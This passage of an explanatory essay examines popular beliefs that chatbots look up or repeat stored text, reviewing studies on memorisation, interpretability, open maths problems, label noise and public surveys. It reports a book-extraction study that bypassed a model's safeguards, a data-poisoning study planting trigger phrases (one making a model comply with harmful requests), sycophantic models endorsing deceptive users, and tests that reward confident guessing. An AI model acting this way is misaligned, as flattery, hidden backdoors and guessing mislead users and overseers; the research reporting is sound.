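| They remember everything about the user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, and the prompt has a limited length | A product may store notes elsewhere and copy them into the prompt |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights that also hold knowledge and skills |
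| They think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is one question, and having beliefs or intentions is another |

Lin traces these mistakes to four distinctions that people overlook. They confuse the first stage of training with the finished product, which may include a search engine or a calculator. In one of his examples, a language model with access to genetics databases still predicted one token at a time, but it scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. People also confuse everything a model could write with the one answer they saw, although a different prompt or temperature might have produced a better or worse one.

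Another distinction is between information in the weights, in the prompt and in files outside the model. Someone who overlooks this may think the model had memorised a fact that came from a web search. Lin's last distinction is between competence and agency. A model's ability to solve an equation reliably is not, by itself, a reason to attribute wishes to it.

This kind of mistake can affect rules as well as conversations. Lin quotes a policy from the publisher SAGE, which warns authors that a language model could reproduce significant chunks of existing text without citation. He accepts that this happens, but thinks the warning encourages people to think of the model as a lookup table. An author who checks for copied sentences may miss a more common problem, where the model reproduces the structure of someone else's argument in new words.

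### Passages a model can recite

A model's weights can be too small to store all of its training text word for word. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, or about 0.4 bits per token. English text needs roughly one bit per letter even under very tight compression, and a token is often several letters long. The weights could still contain parts of the text, especially passages that appear on many websites, because training repeatedly adjusts the weights towards those passages.

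*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a particular book a model can reproduce. For each short excerpt of a book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the excerpt as memorised if that probability was above one half. This is a demanding standard, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average.

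By this measure Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, the figure was 0.13 per cent. The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested, and that models differed widely, so the result for one model and one book is weak evidence about others.

Commercial chatbots can recite too, although their makers try to prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1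 produced 4 per cent before refusing to continue. That last figure is hard to interpret, since a model can have memorised more than it will output.

These results show that Chiang was wrong to say that an approximation is all anyone will ever get, since some models can reproduce the exact words of a famous novel. But the researchers had to supply the opening and then ask repeatedly, which is unlike typing a question and receiving a stored reply. Even when a model recites a passage, it has no file that a user or developer could open to find it, and nothing marks where accurate quotation becomes invention.

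Memorisation also matters for privacy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* and found that some misunderstood how the system produces answers, which made it harder for them to judge the risks of sharing personal details. If a company trains a later model on its users' conversations, that model may memorise a detail and reveal it to someone else. People who believe that models never store anything would underestimate this risk, while those who think every conversation goes straight into an archive that other users can search would overestimate it.

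### Repeating the user

Chatbots can also repeat the opinions of the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with people who responded to the same accounts of personal behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than the people did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody.

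The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. This helps explain why sycophancy persists, since training models on what users like tends to reward it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

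Sycophancy gives some support to people who call chatbots parrots, but not to the repetition belief as defined earlier, because the opinion the model repeats comes from the user's prompt and need not be in the training data. A sycophantic model can tell each side of a quarrel that the other is to blame, whereas an archive would give both the same stored reply. ELIZA also echoed its users by turning their words into questions, but its patterns could not choose between agreeing and disagreeing.

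### Tracing an answer inside the model

A chatbot's outputs alone rarely show whether it worked out an answer or remembered it. If it correctly names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it may have linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, or it may have absorbed a sentence that mentions Dallas and Austin together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku to distinguish between these explanations. They identified patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and traced how some patterns strengthen or weaken others.

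In the Dallas question, the pattern for Dallas activated patterns for Texas, which combined with those for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with those for California while the model was working, it answered "Sacramento". A stored sentence about Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the intermediate step was part of the calculation. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a remembered association and a two-step inference.

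When researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", patterns for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. It went on to write a line about a starving rabbit. The researchers had thought it might write most of the line before looking for a rhyme, because it produces one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model outputs one token per run, but it can prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

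Another of their examples gives more support to the repetition belief. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the approximate size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, and reached 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation resembled what people write about addition, but the model had calculated the sum by a method nobody had taught it.

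The method has serious limits. The researchers said it gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the steps through a substitute that only approximates the original model, so they checked their conclusions by intervening in the original. The work shows that real intermediate steps occur, but not how often.

A second approach is to examine the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents had contributed to particular answers from two models made by the company Cohere. The estimates came from calculating how an answer's probability would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. The study compared 40 factual questions with 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, such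 as finding the slope of a line.

The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but seldom the answers to the reasoning questions or their intermediate steps. For the reasoning questions, many of these documents showed how to solve a problem of the same kind, for example with a formula or a piece of code. The same document also tended to influence the answers to several questions that needed the same method but had different numbers.

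Five million documents are a small sample of the models' training data, so the missing answers could have been elsewhere in it. But the sample did contain many factual answers, which suggests that the lookup belief is closer to the truth for "Which city is the Colosseum in?" than for a sum. The Colosseum's location must have appeared in the training data in some form, whereas a model can learn a procedure for addition and apply it to numbers that never appeared together there.

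### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems give a cleaner test, because the training data contains no answer to find. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and hundreds of them remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI on 68 of his conjectures. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting, and that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

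Models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The researchers gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, without human guidance or internet access, and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models could consult 476,000 stored mathematics papers dated up to 2022. None of the papers contained a solution, because nobody knew one when the test began in August 2026.

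A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Some of the failures may come from having to write proofs in Lean, since a model might find the right argument and then exhaust its budget writing it out. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI result that took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

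With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. The researchers' 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. All this cost more than $220,000. The researchers reported the failures as well as the successes, which AI companies had mostly not done when announcing mathematical results.

One of the five solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that lowered this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not fall below some fixed positive value. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough.

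GPT-6 Astra proved another conjecture, about the prime numbers that divide sums of pairs, in all four attempts. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the proofs contained three distinct arguments, which led to results of different strength. A system retrieving a stored proof would more likely have returned the same one each time.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the test, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Because the total includes solutions by anyone, it is not the score of one model under the rules of the test.

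AI has also solved open problems other than Erdős's conjectures. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI proved a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove, and that Brian had since tried several more times to prove. Brian, who had earlier rated the problem "moderately interesting", planned to write up the solution for publication.

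### What sceptics can still say

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the models merely combined known methods in new ways. Adamczewski and Bloom take this objection seriously, writing that solutions to open problems often arrange existing ideas differently, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Bloom adds that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Experts have not yet fully digested the five new proofs, but one is short and relies on counting the same objects in two ways, a method mathematicians have used for generations.

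This reply defends the repetition belief by changing it. A person who says that a chatbot "only recombines" text usually means that it cannot produce anything its sources did not already contain. But if recombining includes disproving a conjecture that had stood since 1931, the word no longer implies that limit. Most human mathematicians also work by combining known methods. To show that a limit remains, the sceptic would need to name a task that recombination cannot do and check whether models fail at it.

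One candidate is finding good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, and that Erdős was as celebrated for the problems he posed. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the important intermediate statements than to prove them. It is unknown whether models can do this well, and a score on a list of problems that Bloom chose does not measure it.

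Another objection is that models can fail when familiar puzzles are slightly changed. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) rewrote school mathematics problems and added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

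Such failures are a good reason to distrust a high score on familiar questions, but they don't fit well with the belief that models look up answers. No stored solution gives 185 for Oliver's kiwis. The models had learned that numbers in a word problem usually matter and applied this where it was false, as a hurried pupil might. The test covered models from 2024. Newer models may avoid this trap and have solved much harder problems, but that doesn't guarantee they will avoid other traps.

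The most convincing evidence for a limited version of the belief that chatbots repeat their training text comes from tasks in which the method stays the same and only the familiarity of the answer changes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. A person following the rule would find both equally easy. The same team later found a weaker form of this effect in OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

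The belief is true only to a degree. Training makes a model more reliable on familiar material than on unfamiliar material, and the model can recite some widely copied texts. This is a good reason to check a chatbot's answer to an unusual question, even when it sounds as fluent as the answer to a common one, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what the model can do.

Bender and her colleagues held that no one's intention lies behind a model's sentences and that no one is accountable for their truth. This claim about meaning also survives, mostly because these experiments do not test it. A computer can confirm that a proof in Lean is correct without anyone settling whether the model meant it. Most answers people get from chatbots can't be checked this way, and someone has to take responsibility for them.

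## "Garbage in, garbage out"

Charles Babbage, who designed the engine that Lovelace wrote about, recalled that two members of the British Parliament had each asked him, about an earlier calculating machine, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question.

The question was better than Babbage made it sound, and his plans for the Analytical Engine contain a partial answer. When the engine needed a logarithm, it was to stop and ring a bell, and an attendant would fetch a punched card with a number and its logarithm. The engine would subtract the number on the card from the one it needed, and if the difference was not zero, it would ring a louder bell and reject the card. It would therefore have caught a card for the wrong number, because it had the right number to compare it with.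 It would not have detected a wrong logarithm on a card with the right number, so Babbage planned to have the engine compute and punch the cards itself.

The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" came from people who worked with early electronic computers. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the earliest known printed use, from an Indiana newspaper, The Hammond Times, of 10 November 1957. Wikipedia had credited a 1963 report, according to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* In the 1957 article, the Army mathematician William Mellin explained that a sloppily programmed problem will produce an equally incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself". He was talking about programs and did not mention data, so in its first known use the phrase expressed something close to the programming belief.

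The phrase's meaning soon widened. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found a consultant using it in a business journal in 1959. By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was explaining it as a point about the quality of the information people fed into a computer. *GIGO (1961)*, a message on a linguists' mailing list, quotes an American vice-admiral who used it in July 1961 to blame the operators. That December, W. E. Patton, a reader of the Los Angeles Times, complained that data-processing people had coined the word "Gigo" to "defend their position".

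### A ceiling on quality

Applied strictly to AI, the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" means that a system's output can never be better than its input. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes the same idea as a survey item, "AI is only as good as the data it is given".

People often use the slogan to mean something milder, such as that bad data often does harm or that biased data gives biased results. Both statements are largely true, but neither implies the strict claim that a system's output can never be better than its data. A pupil with a bad textbook usually learns less than one with a good textbook, but some pupils still notice the book's mistakes. Cases of harm can't establish the strict claim, however many someone collects, because they show only what tends to happen, while a single clear exception is enough to refute it.

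### Where bad data did harm

The best-known case of bias concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. It calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

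The algorithm predicted how much each patient's health care would cost, and health systems took a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But the United States had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients received lower scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the evidence comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the inequality in spending clearly carried over into care.

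Deliberately planted data can do damage in much smaller amounts than researchers had thought. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model that would be an impractical number of pages, so growth in training data seemed to offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally.

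The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size of model. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents supplied about 420,000 of them, or roughly one in 620,000. At the 0.1 per cent share that earlier researchers had assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents. In smaller experiments, the researchers planted one trigger that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their percentage. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching effect only slowly.

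These models are much smaller than the K2 Team's largest, and a chatbot that suddenly writes gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. But the result does rule out the idea that a huge quantity of good text will dilute a little bad text. It also fits poorly with a strict reading of the slogan, because the planted documents ruined the output when the trigger was present, but the models still wrote coherently without it.

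The slogan is closest to strictly true when developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such a series of models breaks down. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this collapse as inevitable if every generation after the first trains only on generated data.

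One reason is that rare material disappears. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular disease, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. The chance that 1,000 sentences from the model never mention the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any model after it can learn about the disease. Real training sets are vastly larger than 1,000 sentences, but they also contain much rarer material.

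The obvious remedy is to keep adding real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which are mostly used for images, on simple artificial data and found that the output stayed stable when 90 per cent of the data in each round was fresh. Researchers disagree about how well this remedy works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies in which keeping all the earlier data alongside the generated data limited the damage, but also a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist in mixtures of the two.

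*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists another remedy, which is to score the generated samples with a verifier and train only on the good ones. The verifier lets the system test the data against something else, as Babbage's louder bell was meant to do, so the next model need not inherit every mistake of the last one. Such a safeguard matters now that developers such as the K2 Team routinely train on generated text.

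### Mostly wrong labels

Researchers can test whether an image classifier can be more accurate than its training data by adding a known amount of error to the labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image received its correct label once and a randomly chosen label 100 times. A random label is right one time in ten, so a picture of a 7 had about 11 labels of "7" and about 10 of each other digit. Roughly 89 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the best network trained on them identified 91 per cent of the digits in a separate, correctly labelled test.

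A network that fitted these labels perfectly would give "7" a probability of 11/101, or 10.9 per cent, and every other digit 9.9 per cent. Its confidence would be very low, but it would be right every time, because a classifier answers with its most probable label. During training, the pushes towards the nine wrong digits roughly cancel one another and leave a small push towards the right one.

The researchers got similar results on harder images. Trained with ten random labels for each correct one, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 85 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with many more categories, they added five random labels for each correct one, and the right answer was among the network's top five guesses for 70 per cent of the pictures.

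Rolnick and colleagues measured when the method breaks down. When they made some wrong labels more common than others, performance barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. The networks also needed a minimum number of correct labels. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

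Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, when errors are spread evenly, certain networks with enough data can do as well as possible so long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, so the experiment with 89 per cent wrong labels was just inside it. Past the limit, the right label is no longer the most common, so the data no longer indicates which label is right.

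Someone defending the slogan could fairly object that the pictures were good and only the labels were garbage, although the network had only the labels from which to learn what the pictures showed. A more serious objection is that random labels are an artificial kind of error, because people often make the same mistakes as one another.

### A hundred weak chess players

Records of chess games contain real human mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 50 million weights on the written records of online games. The model learned to predict the next character of a record without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers trained separate versions on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, then measured each version's strength against a chess engine. A version lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move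 in five attempts.

The versions trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score more than nine points out of ten. So the version trained on the weakest players would have easily beaten the best players in its training data. It played this well only when the researchers set the sampling temperature close to zero, so that it nearly always chose its most probable move.

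An example with 100 weak players looking at the same position shows why the temperature matters. Forty of them find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among six wrong moves. A model that has learned these proportions exactly and picks moves at random in those proportions will find the best move 40 per cent of the time, the same as copying a randomly chosen player. If it always plays the most common move instead, it will find the best move every time, even though most of the players it learned from got the position wrong.

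Under the sampling formula given earlier, the best move's probability rises from 40 per cent at T = 1 to 73 per cent at T = 0.5 and 98 per cent at T = 0.25. The training data is the same at every temperature.

If 45 of the 100 players instead make the same tempting blunder, 30 find the best move, and the other 25 choose various other moves, copying a player at random gives the best move 30 per cent of the time. Choosing the most common move gives the blunder every time, so lowering the temperature makes the model worse than the average player. A low temperature removes mistakes that vary from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent. Similarly, the method worked on the wrongly labelled digits only as long as the right label was the most common. This may also explain why a few hundred planted documents can be so effective, since they all pair the same trigger with the same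 kind of output, and presumably nothing else in the training data contradicts them.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of the point about copying. In their simplified setting, a model that samples in exact proportion to its training data cannot beat the best expert it learned from, but one that samples at a low temperature can if the most common choice is good often enough. Their chess results fit this. At a temperature near zero, the weakest version's estimated chance of winning improved by about two percentage points on an average move but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if the gain came mainly from avoiding occasional blunders.

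The version trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect those players' moves were too alike. They did find less variety in that data, though they could measure it only in positions that occurred often.

A defender can still correctly say that the good moves were in the games all along, so nothing came out that had not gone in. But the limit is now set by everything one could work out from all the games together, rather than by the quality of the games. Nobody knows how high that limit is for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond any human expert.

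Evidence for anything like that has to come from elsewhere, usually from systems that get feedback on their attempts. Samuel's checkers program learned by looking ahead and did not need games by better players, and the K2 Team's verifiers reward any attempt that works. One can call this feedback "input" too, but the rules of checkers and the result of running a program are not human writing, and they don't get worse when people play or write badly.

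### False statements from true data

The slogan also encourages people to think that error-free data would give error-free answers, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) dispute in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument starts by assuming training data with no errors. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If someone's birthday appears only once in the data, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all, the rest of the data won't help the model work it out. The model has still learned from many examples that a question about a birthday is usually followed by a date. Next-token prediction trains it to match what text looks like, and a wrong date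 can look as plausible as the right one.

The researchers make this precise by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two corrections

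One correction is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training data, which ordinary next-token training keeps small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write many false ones.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect, using a method of Turing's. If many of the things in a sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. They conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The figure is an illustration and does not measure how often a finished chatbot invents facts.

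A machine that never makes this kind of error is easy to build. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or answer a fixed list of questions from a table and refuse the rest. People who hold the lookup belief imagine that a chatbot is the second kind of machine. Chatbots state falsehoods partly because their developers trained them to do something more ambitious.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to build a model that guesses. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)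 makes the same criticism, and adds that language models used as graders often favour long answers and miss subtle errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, and take away nine points for a wrong answer. A model that is 80 per cent sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average if it answered, so it would do better to say that it does not know. At 95 per cent it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and should answer. The training data stays the same. Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in people regarding invented facts as a fixable problem, but readers can check the arithmetic behind the incentive themselves. The proposal helps only if the people who run influential tests adopt it.

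The researchers list "garbage in, garbage out" as one of several causes of false statements. Models repeat errors from the web, so they make more errors than they would if trained on clean data. Other causes include questions unlike anything in the training data and models that are badly suited to a task. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the data cannot explain the difference. They also note that the training after pretraining reduces some of the errors models pick up from the web, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which makes the finished model more accurate in those cases than the text it was trained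 on.

### Looking in the wrong place

A test that rewards guessing and the boat that circled in the lagoon for points are both examples of badly chosen goals. The health-cost algorithm also had a badly chosen goal, although people usually cite it as a case of bad data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* attributes the problem to a mismatch between target and proxy. Cost was easy to measure and the health systems had good records of it, but it depends on insurance, referrals and access to doctors, so it was a poor substitute for need.

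The remedy was to predict something else, such as a patient's number of active chronic conditions. That number is closer to what the health systems wanted to know, and researchers could get it from the same kind of patient data. Obermeyer and colleagues later helped develop a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

"Garbage in, garbage out" directs attention to the data and away from the goal of the training. A hospital guided by the slogan would have audited its billing records, found them accurate and kept the algorithm. Patton had a similar worry in his 1961 letter. He wanted computer departments to stop blaming the input and to design systems with controls that ensured the right result.

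## How many people hold each belief

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28 per cent said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent said a person in the background writes each answer.

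Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, calculated these shares from data the two organisations released. By this calculation, about 45 per cent held the lookup belief. The script option used the words "prewritten responses", which suggests finished replies. If most respondents read it that way, about two thirds of American adults thought that a chatbot fetches something already written.

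Another survey question was about how AI systems learn to write. The most accurate answer, that the system read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39 per cent. Another 33 per cent thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, which is close to a pure form of the programming belief. A further 23 per cent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. This is partly true, because developers fine-tune models on responses that people have written, but the model keeps no list of them. Mishra does not account for the remaining 5 per cent. Older people tended to choose the programmers' rules, while Generation Z, the youngest adults, were most often right.

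More people were right about how the system learned than about how it answers, so at least 11 per cent of the sample knew that it had learned from text but did not think that it guesses words. Someone could hold both views by imagining that the system read books and websites and then stored them. Knowing where a chatbot's abilities come from therefore does not rule out the lookup belief.

### What the database answer means

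The shares for the four answers about ChatGPT add up to 100 per cent, so people who didn't know the answer must either have picked one anyway or been left out of the figures.

Random guessing cannot explain the result, though. Random guessers would choose the person in the background as often as the database. Only 6 per cent chose the person in the background, so random guessers made up at most 24 per cent of the sample and added at most 6 points to each answer. This leaves at least 39 per cent who chose the database for a reason. Half-informed guessing is harder to rule out, because people with no settled view may pick the database as the answer that sounds most like a computer.

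Some of the 45 per cent may have been thinking of web search, which ChatGPT already offered by then. Lincroft and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in the quiz for their tool by specifying a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". In one question, a user gives a model three labelled reviews as examples in the prompt, and one of the wrong answers is that the model searches its training data for those reviews and copies the closest stored label. A person who chooses that answer can't have been thinking of a search engine, so this question tests the lookup belief better than the Searchlight question does.

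People also have practical reasons to think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, asked 239 people who use language models whether they ever used them to find facts quickly, "like a search engine", and 68 per cent said yes. An older way of thinking about the internet may matter too. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* cites research from 2008 in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a huge information resource and had no sense of the technology behind it.

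The design of a product can suggest the same idea. In a March 2023 study, *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello gave ten students at an American university a page with a search engine on the left and a chatbot on the right. The chatbot received whatever the students typed into the search engine but had no access to the search results, so it answered only from its weights and the conversation. Four students thought its answers came from the websites on the left. One assumed that it drew on the same resources, "just sort of summarized", and another compared it to the short answers Google puts above its results. Two others said they had no idea how it worked. Ten students are far too few to estimate how common the belief is, and Capra did the analysis alone in under a week, but the study shows how easily a reasonable person can form the lookup belief from what is on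 the screen.

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. That seems plausible, but the survey did not test it, and many of these people evidently know that chatbots make mistakes. In another American survey two months later, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. If both samples represent American adults, at least 19 per cent of American adults held the lookup belief and also knew this. They may think the database contains errors.

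### "Only do what humans tell them to do"

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison report the second survey in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) on a seven-point scale, and with statements about AI making things up on a five-point scale. The table combines all levels of agreement into one figure and all levels of disagreement into another.

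| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| They can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| They can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6% | 25.9% | 48.4% |
| They can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| They should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |
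| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 14.9% | 36.4% | 48.7% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up | 8.6% | 23.7% | 67.6% |

The first statement is a fair summary of the programming belief, and more people agreed with it than disagreed. Only 7.4 per cent agreed strongly and 7.8 per cent disagreed strongly, while 60 per cent chose one of the three middle answers.

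Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Eom and colleagues did not pair the first statement with one of opposite meaning, so their data cannot show how much this bias raised agreement. The last row of the table shows that at most 8.6 per cent of respondents could have agreed with everything, because only that many agreed that an AI with internet access never makes things up. Even if all of them also agreed with the first statement, 36 per cent of the remaining respondents did too. Milder forms of the bias could affect many more people. A simple check would be to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as that generative AI sometimes does things nobody told it to do.

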